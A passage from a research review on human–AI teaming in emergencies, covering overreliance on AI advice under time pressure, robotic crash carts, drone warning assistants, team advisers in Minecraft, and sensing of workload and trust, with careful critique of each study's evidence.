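The 2026 paper also looks at whether the extra reliance led to more errors. It counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 decisions with AI, or about 7%, an expert whose own estimate was correct switched to a wrong one that agreed with the AI. Other medical specialties have reported rates of 6% to 11%. The number of these errors was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 decisions each.

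However, the wrong answers were further off under the countdown, missing the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. Each average comes from only 19 answers, so Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference statistically, and a few difficult images could account for much of it. Across all decisions with AI, the average error was almost the same with the countdown (12.2 points) as without it (11.7).

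The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but it did worse around the 25% threshold, where it led experts to correct 29 wrong answers and abandon 38 right ones. The average error is therefore of little use to a laboratory that cares mostly about which samples qualify for the test.

### Trauma clinicians who decide before the advice appears

The children's trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues comes closer to emergency work. Thirty-five clinicians from six US health systems each judged 12 cases, which the researchers had adapted from real resuscitations and chosen because the right treatment was hard to determine. In three cases, the clinicians had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings during the spoken report and marked the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, once the report ended, the same display also showed a simulated AI's risk estimate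 and its recommendations on blood transfusion and brain surgery.

One clinician had technical trouble, which left 34 who each made two decisions in each of 12 cases, or 816 decisions in total. Clinicians were more likely to be right with information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an odds ratio of 1.80 would raise a 55% chance of being right without support to about 69%.

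Information alone had an odds ratio of 1.26 (interval 0.79 to 1.98), so it may have helped or done nothing. The difference between information alone and information with recommendations could also be due to chance. The results support the full display over no display, but they don't establish that the recommendations helped.

The timing of the answers makes this even less certain. In about half of the decisions, clinicians chose an answer before hearing any examination findings, and they later changed only 11% of their answers. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were due to come with a recommendation, they moved on to the next case before it appeared.

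| What happened | Correct recommendation (306 decisions) | Incorrect recommendation (102 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Had the right answer already and kept it | 88 | 29 |
| Had a wrong answer already and kept it | 51 | 26 |
| Gave or changed to the right answer afterwards | 44 | 7 |
| Gave or changed to a wrong answer afterwards | 18 | 8 |
| Ran out of time without answering | 2 | 1 |

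In this experiment, clinicians ignored correct recommendations much more often than they followed incorrect ones. When a correct recommendation contradicted an answer they had already given, they switched to the right answer 15 times and kept the wrong one 51 times. When an incorrect recommendation contradicted a right answer, they switched twice and kept their answer 29 times. Another six wrong answers came from clinicians who had waited for the incorrect recommendation before answering, though some of them might have been wrong without it.

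Some of the benefit also seems to have arisen before the recommendations could have any effect. Clinicians chose some of their final answers while the report was still playing, when the two displays were identical. Of these answers, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone. This comparison leaves out people who later corrected themselves, which slightly inflates the 64%. Differences between the cases, or chance, may explain the rest of the gap.

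Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the clinicians resisted the advice because they had already committed themselves, they were experts, and many worried about relying on the system too much. Twelve said afterwards that they had ignored the recommendations, while 18 said they had considered them. One emergency physician found even wrong recommendations useful because they made the physician stop and think.

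The experiment can't show what time pressure contributed, because every case had a time limit. The limit was also fairly generous, since clinicians ran out of time in only eight of the 816 decisions. But the experiment does reveal a problem that on-screen puzzles don't, which is that evidence in a resuscitation arrives bit by bit, and the software has to wait for it too. A recommendation early in the report would reach clinicians before they had made up their minds, so it would be more likely both to anchor their judgment and to be wrong. If the software waits for all the findings, its advice will be better, but many clinicians will already have acted.

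### Who is most likely to follow a wrong recommendation

Swaroop and colleagues found that overreliance was fairly stable within a person. They split participants into two halves by how often they followed inferior or wrong advice. A person's half in the first ten minutes predicted their half in the next ten, with or without time pressure. The half who overrelied less did better with advice than either the AI alone or people without advice. Under time pressure, the half who overrelied more did better than people without advice but no better than the AI alone.

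People who rely heavily on the AI might need different treatment from those who are more sceptical. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the heavy reliers scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Answering first took the sceptical people longer and did not make them more accurate. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody has shown that a system can sort clinicians in this way. Personality questionnaires would not help much, since Swaroop and colleagues found only weak and uncertain links between reliance and traits such as neuroticism and the enjoyment of effortful thinking. A hospital would have to observe how people respond to wrong advice, perhaps during simulator training.

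Experience seems to have affected the pathologists' reliance on the machine more than the countdown did. Rosbach and colleagues grouped them into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15, and the reliance score fell by 0.06 with each band. The gap between the least and most experienced is therefore about 0.18, three times the rise under time pressure. However, only two of the 28 had less than five years of experience, so the estimate for beginners is weak. Reliance was also lower among pathologists who had been confident in their unaided estimates. People who rely less on a machine will also miss some of its good advice.

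A comparison from education gives similar evidence. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors and online workers judged tutoring decisions with help from an AI. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 76%. Both figures include mistakes that people would have made anyway, but they suggest that experiments on laypeople overstate how readily experts follow a machine, and that expertise offers only partial protection.

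Rank could separately affect how readily people follow the AI. In the trauma experiment, a surgical resident said they might be afraid to go against the AI in real time, because they would assume its training reflected the best standard of care. A senior surgeon said they trusted their colleagues because they knew how those colleagues had trained, but had no such confidence in the AI. The experiment was online, so nobody else could see whose advice the resident rejected.

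### A robot in a smoke-filled corridor

The pressure in all these experiments was mild, since participants faced a clock and perhaps lost a small bonus, but no one was in danger. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech ran an experiment closer to a real emergency. Participants followed a guide robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot performed badly on the way. While they were in the room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. In the corridor, the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

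All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it fail. In small additional trials, some people still followed its directions when it pointed them to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Robinette's team had expected people to stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes, as participants had in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency. People may therefore be more cautious when they fill in a questionnaire or click through a virtual building than they would be in smoke.

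The result is striking but hard to attribute to time pressure. No comparison group chose a route without time pressure, so the participants may have followed the robot because it looked official, because it was the only guide in sight, or because they assumed that a university would not lead them into danger. In the main experiment, they also had no clear evidence that the robot's exit was worse. The dark room trials are better evidence of overreliance, but they had few participants. The participants were also members of the public in an unfamiliar building, whereas a firefighter would be trained to find a way out.

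The evidence is therefore weakest for experts in real emergencies, which is where emergency services need it most. Time pressure makes laypeople follow more wrong advice when they see the advice before making their own judgment, at least in puzzles and prediction tasks. Pathologists gave a machine somewhat more weight under a countdown but did not make more errors at the threshold that mattered. Robinette's participants felt real urgency but were not experts. The trauma clinicians worked at a computer and always had a deadline, so their study had no comparison without time pressure.

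### What a decisive experiment would need

Researchers could give experienced trauma teams comparable cases in a simulator, some with a patient stable enough for the team to think and consult and others with a patient who deteriorates until someone acts. Teams would receive no advice, advice before they stated a plan, or advice after it, and some of the advice would be wrong. Intensive-care researchers have already used a simulator to test how doctors respond to deliberately unsafe advice, so the approach is practical.

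Teams without advice are needed for comparison, because hurry causes mistakes even when there is no machine to follow. Suppose that teams with plenty of time choose the wrong treatment in 20% of cases without advice and 30% with wrong advice, so the advice adds ten percentage points. If the figures for hurried teams are 35% and 55%, the advice adds 20 points, and time pressure has doubled the harm from following the machine. If they are 35% and 45%, hurried teams make more mistakes, but the wrong advice still adds only ten points.

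The experiment would also have to be much larger than existing ones. If pathologists abandoned correct answers in 7% of decisions without a countdown and 10% with one, researchers would need about 1,350 decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every decision were independent. Rosbach and colleagues had 280. A simulated resuscitation takes a whole team and yields only a few decisions, so several hospitals would probably have to run the same cases and pool their results.

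If wrong advice did more harm to hurried teams only when they saw it before the leader stated a plan, software could wait until after the plan to show its advice, though the leader might then ignore correct advice. If wrong advice did more harm both before and after the plan, waiting would not be enough, and the hospital would have to decide which recommendations were reliable enough to show during the first minutes.

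## Whether a communicating partner lightens the work or adds to it

A message from a machine can save a nurse a search or remind a team that a dose is due, but people have to hear it, understand it and sometimes check it, often while others are talking. Even software that waits for the leader's plan before showing advice takes up the team's time once the advice appears.

A rough calculation shows when a message saves time. Suppose it has a probability p of saving one person s seconds. It takes c seconds to hear, n people hear it, and someone spends v seconds checking it. On average, the team gains time if

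p × s > n × c + v

For example, a nurse who doesn't know which drawer of an unfamiliar cart holds a drug might need 15 seconds to find it. If there is an even chance that the nurse already knows, a message naming the drawer saves 7.5 seconds on average. If five people hear a one-second message that needs no checking, it takes up five seconds of the team's time and is worth sending. A two-second message takes up ten seconds, which is more than it saves.

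These numbers are illustrative, and the formula weights everyone's seconds equally. Someone doing chest compressions can listen without stopping, but a leader interrupted while calculating a dose may have to start again. A message that prevents a serious mistake is worth sending even if it wastes some time.

### Finding the right drawer

The layout of crash carts varies between hospitals, so staff often rummage through the drawers while a patient waits. Two Cornell University studies in 2025 tested carts, operated by a hidden person, that pointed people to the right drawer.

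Tanjim and colleagues began their laboratory study with a pilot of 19 people. The cart's first phrase was "Kindly open drawer 1", and people often started searching before it had finished. Alert sounds were no better, because people couldn't tell what they meant. For the main study, the researchers shortened the phrase to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers so nobody had to count them.

Each of the 84 participants then did three five-minute procedures, and the researchers moved the supplies to different drawers each time. In one procedure, the cart spoke the drawer numbers and flashed its lights when a drug was due. In another, it flashed a light on the correct drawer and gave the drug reminders by voice. In the third, it gave no help. Participants reported the lowest workload with spoken drawer numbers and light reminders, and found this version the most useful and easiest to use. The version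 with drawer lights and spoken reminders came second.

This result is surprising because a light would seem to suit a drawer number, which only the person at the cart needs, and speech would seem to suit a reminder that a drug is due, which the whole team needs. A spoken number may work better because it reaches a nurse who is still looking at the patient, whereas a light helps only once the nurse turns to the cart. A flashing reminder may work better because people can notice it without breaking off a conversation, whereas a spoken one interrupts everyone. The study can't confirm either explanation because the researchers switched both channels at once, and no cart in the main study used speech for both jobs or lights for both.

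Which version of the cart people used also affected their opinion of it more than their workload. It accounted for 38% to 45% of the variation in each person's usefulness ratings, but only 8% to 16% of the variation in their workload ratings. The setting probably favoured the cart, because more than half of the participants had no clinical background and the supplies kept moving, so nobody could learn where they were. A nurse who restocks the same cart every week would benefit less.

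### The cart in a noisier room

Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, took the cart to a two-day training event for hospital staff. The 115 participants included nurses, doctors in advanced training, and specialists who support children and families in hospital. Each group of nine or ten had 15 minutes to treat a manikin representing a one-year-old boy whose heart had stopped after a tube draining fluid from his brain failed. Actors playing his relatives cried, shouted and interrupted with questions.

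Four groups used a cart that lit up the right drawer, four used one that gave the drawer number by voice, and four used an ordinary cart. Two physician assistants operated the robotic carts. The voice version asked which item the person was looking for. After the person answered, the operator looked the item up in a catalogue, and the cart announced the drawer. This exchange was much longer than the single phrase in the laboratory.

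Participants had only ten minutes between scenarios, and 45 of them completed the workload questionnaire: 19 of the 39 who used the voice cart, 11 of the 38 who used the cart with lights and 15 of the 38 who used the ordinary cart. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the carts made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

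| Workload scale | All three carts | Voice against lights | Voice against ordinary cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scales together | 0.086 | – | – |
| Effort | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Mental demand | 0.054 | 0.042 | No difference reported |
| Frustration | 0.154 | – | – |
| Time demand | 0.402 | – | – |
| Own performance | 0.642 | – | – |
| Physical demand | 0.696 | – | – |

The researchers write in their abstract that speech significantly reduced both mental demand and effort compared with the lights and with the ordinary cart. Their results support this for effort, but for mental demand they support only the comparison with the lights. The overall test for mental demand narrowly missed significance, as did the test of all the scales together.

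The finding on effort is more reliable, since its p-value of 0.006 would pass a strict correction for testing six scales. But the analysis treats the 45 people as independent when they came from at most 12 groups. If one group had a calm leader, all its members may have found the work easier, whatever the cart did. The people who found time for the questionnaire may also have differed from those who didn't.

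Frustration was somewhat higher with the robotic carts, though this could be chance. People sometimes asked for items that were not in the cart, and the operators had no phrase to tell them so. One operator suggested adding such a phrase. Without it, a nurse might wait for an answer that never comes and lose more time than with an ordinary cart.

Neither study measured how quickly people found supplies or gave drugs, although the researchers filmed both. We know that some participants felt less burdened, but not whether a patient would have received epinephrine any sooner. A cart that also moves can create new problems, such as getting in people's way.

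### Advice that specialists had to filter

Medical advice needs more checking than a drawer number, which needs almost none because the nurse will see at once whether the drug is there. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, and doctors have to give fluids, insulin and potassium in carefully controlled amounts. Monzani and colleagues asked 12 specialists in childhood diabetes, with an average of ten years' experience, to lead teams through a simulated case. They could consult the GPT-4 chatbot throughout, which had the current guidelines and could do calculations.

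Afterwards, the specialists rated the chatbot on scales from −3 to +3, where ratings below −0.8 count as negative. They gave it +1.4 for novelty, but −1.2 for efficiency, −1.1 for dependability and −1.05 for clarity. In interviews, they described wordy recommendations that they had to filter and verify when they were busiest. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word answer takes nearly 40 seconds to read, before anyone checks it against the patient's results.

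Monzani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot increased the specialists' mental load. They may be right, but their evidence comes from the interviews. Nobody managed the case without the chatbot for comparison, and the questionnaire measured user experience, not workload. The researchers also set out to assess performance, but they report no treatment times, errors or outcomes. Even if the teams disliked the chatbot, they could have treated the simulated child better or worse with it.

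The specialists were also unlikely to need this tool. All of them belonged to the working group on Italy's guidelines for the condition, so they had little to learn from software that could repeat guidelines. In the formula above, p was close to zero. A junior doctor might have gained more from the same answers but would have been less able to spot a mistake in them.

Some of the ratings are a poor guide to current systems because GPT-4 dates from 2023. A newer model would probably give shorter and clearer answers if its designers instructed it to. But doctors would still need time to check a treatment recommendation, however brief.

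### When the same directions come from a robot

Spenceley and Mehta (2026), in *When robots reshape teams*, kept the messages the same and changed who appeared to send them. They recruited 42 people, mostly young adults, to search a burning virtual building in pairs. One person was the mission commander, and the other was a safety officer who monitored dangerous gas. A third team member, the navigator, suggested where to go, but only when asked. Each pair did ten three-minute searches. In five, the navigator was a researcher posing as another participant, and in the other five it was a virtual robot that a hidden researcher operated with recorded phrases.

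Commanders trusted the robot less than the human navigator, even though both gave the same directions. Safety officers, who interacted less with the navigator, showed no reliable difference in trust. Neither role reported more or less mental effort with the robot than with the human.

Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human navigator and 4.21 with the robot, a difference that could be due to chance. Going by the reported test, the true difference could be anywhere from about a quarter of a victim more per search with the robot to 1.3 fewer, so the result doesn't show that the two were equally good. Finding one fewer victim in every four or five would matter a great deal in a real search.

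The clearest difference was in how long teams stopped, which rose from 1.0 seconds with the human navigator to 6.2 with the robot, though this varied widely between teams. Spenceley and Mehta interpret these pauses as a sign that commanders had to reorient the team because they trusted the robot less. But they define the measure once as time spent standing still to plan and once as time without communication, and these could have quite different causes.

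Spenceley and Mehta also recorded the participants' brain activity and found that it was slightly more synchronised within pairs when the navigator was a robot. They suggest this may be a hidden drawback of working with a robot, because teams with more synchrony found fewer victims. This evidence is weak because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. If they tested all 32 electrodes on each of their five measures, chance alone would produce about eight significant differences, and they report six.

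The two participants may also have trusted the robot less because they had been introduced only to the human navigator. Before the experiment, they had spent five to ten minutes planning an imaginary picnic with the researcher who later played that role. A rescue crew that trains with its robot might therefore trust it more than these commanders did, and need fewer pauses.

### Warnings about problems nobody has noticed

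The navigator spoke only on request, so it could not help with a problem the team had missed. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues at NASA, tested an assistant that gives warnings without being asked. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. In some trials, one drone's battery drained too quickly, and in others, the weather reduced visibility for all four.

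The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message when the score changed. Once the score reached 50, it recommended a response, such as sending a drone back to base, and selected that response on the screen. The pilot could type "why" to see the reasons, and made the final decision. The researchers scripted the warnings, so the study tested how pilots used them, not whether software could detect the problems.

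| Result | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the weather | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to act on the weather | 33.5 seconds | 66.8 seconds, among the five who acted |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (maximum 46) | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| Trust in the control station (1 to 5) | 4.55 | 4.33 |

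Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference in workload, situation awareness, trust or performance. Their table supports this for the three sets of ratings, but the number of pilots who acted suggests that the assistant helped. Eight pilots dealt with the battery fault only when they had the assistant, and none did so only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur about once in 128 experiments. For the weather, the split was five to none, which would occur about once in 16. The response times also understate the benefit, since they leave out the pilots who never responded.

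The pilots were not under much time pressure. Their ratings of time demand averaged below 2 on a seven-point scale, and they did not find the weather trials harder than the battery trials. Workload was already so low that the assistant had little chance to reduce it. The scripted warnings were always appropriate, and all the pilots followed every recommendation except for one pilot, who acted before a recommendation arrived. A less accurate assistant would have wasted some of the pilots' time on false alarms, and perhaps led some of them to bring back a healthy drone.

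### Advisers that message a whole team

Software that advises several people at once can interrupt all of them, unlike a warning to one pilot. Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) describes a four-year DARPA programme, Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), that tested such software in team missions staged in the video game Minecraft.

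In the programme's third study, 113 teams of three searched a partly collapsed building. A medic identified and treated injuries. An engineer cleared rubble and knew which rooms might collapse. A transporter moved fastest and could detect victims inside a room from a distance. The players talked by voice and had 17 minutes for each of two missions. Six research groups each built an AI adviser, and each adviser sent text messages to 14 teams. Another 14 teams had a human adviser, and 15 had none. The AI advisers were software with no hidden human operator. They could follow what the players did and saw, but they couldn't carry victims or clear rubble.

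Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind*, used tests of gaming, navigation and social skills to identify the teams with the most and the least potential. Across the 53 teams in these two groups, having an adviser did not reliably change the mission score. But AI advisers helped the low-potential teams and may have hindered the high-potential ones. Advised teams also lost less time to collapsing rooms, which trapped players until the engineer came.

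This fits the idea that a message helps people less when they already know what it contains. A strong team has to give the message as much attention as a weak team does, but it saves less effort as a result. The comparison is based on few teams, though. It can have included at most 15 teams without an adviser, and those were split between weak and strong.

In *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) report that even human advisers did not significantly improve performance in this task over having no adviser. Teams advised by Pynadath and colleagues' own software, which sent the fewest messages of all the advisers, had the lowest mission scores. However, these teams had also tended to score lower on gaming skill before the missions, and the software had no model of the task itself.

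The AI advisers seem to have changed how teams talked. Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, used the words in each team's conversation to sort it into one of eight styles, then tracked how teams moved between styles during a mission. Teams with each of the six AI advisers moved between styles differently from unadvised teams, but teams with the human adviser did not reliably differ. The change could be for better or worse, so it alone doesn't show that the advisers helped or harmed.

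Jalal-Kamali and colleagues also warn that the unadvised group had, by chance, stronger teams, which would make the advisers look worse than they were. None of that group's missions fell into the lowest-scoring style, and it had more missions in the highest-scoring style than any other group. But they inferred the teams' strength from conversations during the missions, when the advisers were already sending messages, so the advice could have caused some of the imbalance. Tests that players took before the missions are a more reliable measure of team strength.

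### Encouragement and information

The advisers' messages ranged from a victim's location to general praise. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the messages by content and compared the mix each team received with its score in the second mission.

| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
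| Information | A nearby victim is ready to move | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | Three minutes remain | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Motivation | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" | 30.2% | −0.24 |

Teams tended to score higher when they received a larger share of useful facts and lower when they received a larger share of encouragement. In one 15-minute mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times and praised the team for adapting its behaviour another 11 times, an average of one such message about every 18 seconds.

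These correlations can't establish that encouragement harms teams. Teams that received many messages mostly received encouragement, so the number of interruptions may have mattered more than their content. The six advisers also differed in other ways, and one that constantly encouraged its team may have given poor advice.

Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, examined 2,067 messages from 232 missions. Players could place markers on a shared map to show where they had found victims or hazards. For one adviser, teams that received a larger share of messages about markers placed fewer markers. The reminders may have annoyed people, or the adviser may equally have sent them to teams that were already neglecting their markers. To tell which, researchers would have to choose at random which teams received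 a given type of message.

### What workload ratings can hide

The drone study shows why felt workload is a poor substitute for measured performance. A pilot who doesn't notice a failing battery doesn't have to respond to it, so the mission feels easy. The assistant alerted pilots to the problem, which gave them the extra work of choosing a response and reassigning the drone's route. Equal workload ratings with and without the assistant may therefore mean that it saved as much monitoring work as it added in other tasks. Ratings of situation awareness were no more informative, since they were almost the same in both conditions even though most pilots missed the battery fault when they worked alone.

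Opinions of the partner can be equally unreliable. In ASIST's fourth study, teams of three disposed of virtual bombs against the clock while an AI adviser sent them texts with a choice of replies. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team's performance influenced its members' ratings of their own teamwork but did not significantly affect their ratings of the adviser. A hospital that chose a system by asking staff whether they found it helpful could therefore pick one they like but that makes no difference to patients.

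Felt workload still matters because staff who find a system exhausting may switch it off, and tired people may make mistakes later in a shift that would not show up in a 15-minute simulation. For the crash cart, researchers could time how long the team takes to give a drug after someone requests it, and ask about workload separately. If the team gave the drug sooner but felt more hurried, a hospital could decide whether the time saved was worth the added pressure.

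### Length, channel, recipient and timing

Short messages worked well in these studies when they contained one fact that someone could act on. People waited impatiently for "Kindly open drawer 1" to finish, and the diabetes specialists disliked having to pick out the useful part of a long answer. But several of the drone pilots wanted the assistant to give its reasons without being asked, and one complained that an explanation vanished before there was time to read it. An assistant can meet both wishes by giving the action first and keeping the reasons on a screen. A pilot can then take ten seconds to read about a battery, and a nurse in the middle of a resuscitation can go back to the explanation afterwards.

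The best channel depends on what people are already doing with their eyes and ears. The crash cart studies favour speech for directing someone to an object, but speech could work less well in a room where six people are talking and a monitor is beeping. One of the operators at the training event asked for a volume control for this reason. Text does not compete with conversation, which may be why the ASIST advisers could send so many messages without preventing players from talking. But a trauma leader who is watching the patient would miss most text messages.

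Addressing a message to one person can spare everyone else the interruption, and it may also make a response more likely. Pynadath and colleagues' adviser had two messages about unanswered requests for help. One identified a particular player who had not responded to a teammate, and players then left fewer requests unanswered in 12 of 18 missions. The other suggested that someone should help a player who had several requests outstanding, and the problem eased in only two of 20 missions. People may respond more readily when a message names the person who should act. Pynadath and colleagues also suggest that players may have had good reason to ignore the second message, because the problem it described had almost nothing to do with the score. The adviser sent the first message when unanswered requests were unusually common, so the problem might have eased anyway.

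Timing is the hardest of the four to get right. *Timing the Message* (2025) describes a method that accounts for how long a message takes to deliver, understand and respond to. Suppose epinephrine is due at minute 6. If the reminder takes one second to deliver, understanding it takes two and giving the drug takes 20, the reminder has to start by 5 minutes 37 seconds. The method did better than alternatives that ignored people's reaction times, but the researchers tested it with language models that simulated human listeners.

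A reminder can also come too soon. If the cart announces the drug at minute 4, the nurse may have forgotten by minute 6, and the interruption will not have helped. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) tested language models in group chats and found that they had difficulty choosing when to contribute and tended to speak too early. One response is to have the AI speak rarely. In *Socratic*, Seo, Dias and colleagues (2025) built an AI coach that intervenes when it detects that team members understand the situation differently, and they report that it significantly improved performance with few interventions.

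A fixed schedule will not solve the timing problem, because the time a person needs depends on what else is happening. A nurse with free hands might understand the reminder in two seconds, but the same nurse could need ten while drawing up another drug and answering the leader. The epinephrine would then be late even though the cart gave its reminder on schedule.

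## Whether a partner can sense strain and adapt to it

If the cart could detect that the nurse was busy, it could start the reminder eight seconds earlier to allow for the slower response. It could also hold back its other messages until the drug was given, or send the reminder to someone else. These changes depend on whether software can estimate a person's strain accurately and early enough for the help to matter.

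### How the loop works

An adaptive partner repeats four steps:

1. It collects signals. These can come from the body (heart rate, breathing, sweat, pupil size, brain activity), from the voice, or from the work itself, such as how long someone takes to answer a call.
2. Software turns the signals into an estimate, for example a workload score from 0 to 100, or a person's current trust in the machine.
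3. A rule compares the estimate with a limit and determines whether anything should change.
4. The machine changes what it does. It may take over a task, delay or shorten a message, or call another person to help. It then collects signals again, and these now include the effects of the change.

A single workload score can lead a system to make the wrong change, because two people with the same score may need different help. In *SAHRTA*, Heard and Adams (2020) present a design for human-robot teams that estimates five kinds of workload (cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech) and combines them with a prediction of how well the person will perform next. It then selects a level of autonomy or a way of interacting. For example, a nurse who is listening to three people at once might need a light instead of a spoken reminder, while a colleague doing chest compressions can still listen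 but may need someone to take over.

As early as 2005, Lieutenant Commander Dylan Schmorrow described in an interview with Avionics a military system that delayed low- and medium-priority messages while a soldier was concentrating but still delivered urgent ones. A similar system for drivers would speak a warning such as "low on fuel" when the driver's eyes were already busy.

Shortening messages can harm teamwork. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, had pairs of students work with a scripted software agent. When the agent left out its reasons, participants trusted both the agent and each other less, and rated their teamwork lower. The short explanations had not measurably increased mental demand. A partner that dropped its reasons whenever people seemed busy might therefore save them little effort and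 weaken the team.

### Why one limit is not enough

Suppose a machine helps a nurse whenever the nurse's workload score is 70 or more. Readings taken ten seconds apart are 68, 72, 69, 71, 66, 58 and 49. The machine starts helping at 72, stops at 69, starts again at 71 and stops at 66. The division of work changes four times within 30 seconds, and the nurse has to keep track of who is doing what.

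Using two limits, which engineers call hysteresis, prevents the machine's help from repeatedly switching on and off. If the machine starts helping at a strain score of 70 and stops only below 50, it starts when a nurse's score reaches 72 and continues until the score falls to 49. The gap between the limits is also needed because successful help lowers the score. If the machine takes over the drug timings and the nurse's score drops from 72 to 60, a rule with a single limit of 70 would hand the timings straight back, and the score would rise again. The lower limit has to be below the score that the help itself produces.

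A delay can also make the machine's help steadier. The machine might keep helping for at least 30 seconds once it has started, or wait for two high readings before it starts, although waiting makes the help arrive later. Afergan (2014) suggests two further precautions for drone operators: adapt only when the software is highly confident in its estimate, and change only those parts of the display that the operator has no reason to watch. A mistaken change would then confuse the operator less.

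### How often an alarm would be right

Even an accurate detector of overload can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose people are overloaded 10% of the time, and the detector detects 85% of overloaded moments (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 85% of the others (its specificity). In 1,000 checks, it would raise 85 correct alarms and 135 false ones, so only about 39% of its alarms would be correct. If it checked a nurse every 30 seconds, it would raise about ten correct alarms and 16 false ones an hour, and miss about two moments of overload.

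The cost of a false alarm depends on what the machine does next.

| Change | Cost if the person was coping |
|---|---|
| Takes over a task | The person loses track of it, or both of them do it |
| Delays a message | Useful information arrives late |
| Shortens a message | The person may miss the detail that shows the advice is wrong |
| Calls for help | A colleague leaves another patient |

With these numbers, adapting is worthwhile on average only if the benefit when people need help is at least 1.6 times the harm when they don't. Switching a reminder from speech to a light could easily meet that standard, but taking over the drug timings from a nurse who had them under control might not.

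Waiting for two alarms in a row would raise the share of correct alarms to 78%, if the overload lasts through both checks and the detector's errors are independent. But the detector would miss 28% of overloaded periods instead of 15%, and help would start 30 seconds later. The errors may not be independent, because a slipped electrode will probably give a bad reading both times.

A much larger share of the detector's alarms would be right in a disaster, reaching 85% if people were overloaded half the time. But a team overloaded that often might do nearly as well with a machine that helped constantly, and would then have little need for a detector.

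### Reading workload from the brain and eyes

In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, Barragan, Yang and colleagues (2022) built a workload detector for surgeons who operate through a robot. Ten students passed a needle through a surgical simulator, and some trials included bleeding. The students wore eye-tracking glasses and an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which recorded the brain's electrical activity. The detector distinguished trials with bleeding from those without it with about 80% accuracy.

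The researchers trained the software on the first 60% of each person's data and tested it on the last 20%, so they never tested it on a new person. A hospital would need a detector that works without earlier data from the surgeon, or time to calibrate it for each one. The students also spent equal time on the two kinds of trial. If the detector were 80% accurate on both, but surgeons were overloaded 10% of the time, only 31% of its alarms would be correct.

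It is also unclear whether the detector recognised high workload. The researchers labelled every bleeding trial as high workload, but an experienced surgeon may find a small bleed easy. People also look at different things when blood fills the view, and the software could have picked up this difference in eye movements whether or not anyone was overloaded.

The time needed to sense strain is another limit. In a separate task with eight people and EEG alone, accuracy rose from 68% with ten seconds of data to 78% with 100 seconds. During a cardiac arrest, 100 seconds is most of a two-minute block of compressions. In the bleeding experiment, adding eye tracking reduced the required time to about 25 seconds.

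### Reading trust

Estimating a person's trust in a machine could be as useful as estimating their workload. For example, the machine could change how it advises someone who tends to overrely on it. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) asked ten students to supervise a simulated robot arm that placed coloured blocks on a rack in a space station. The arm's accuracy varied between 90% and 30%. Participants moved a slider whenever their trust changed, while a cap with 62 electrodes recorded their brain activity.

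Bales and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the slider's position. One used the strength of the signals in each region of the brain, and the other used how closely signals from different regions were synchronized. The second usually did better, but its advantage varied greatly, from a 55% to 67% reduction in error for one participant to 5% or less for another.

Each participant had a personal model, which the researchers tested on that person's trust reports from the same session. They chose the test reports at random, so the training data could include a report made moments before one in the test. This is easier than predicting someone's trust on another day. Each model also used 30 brain measures, and one participant reported their trust only 66 times, so the models risked fitting chance patterns.

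Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, used many more sensors. Over four visits, 12 people worked with a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data and was right 67% or 84% of the time. The researchers recorded heart activity, breathing, sweat, eye movements, mouse clicks and EEG. They also used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light into the head to measure changes in the brain's blood oxygen. Participants rated their trust every 45 seconds, which produced 2,304 ratings.

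On trials held back from training, the predictions were typically off by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared errors were 64% smaller than if the model had guessed the average rating every time (Q² = 0.64). But all 12 people had contributed other trials to the training data, and Rindfuss and colleagues say the model still needs to be tested on new people.

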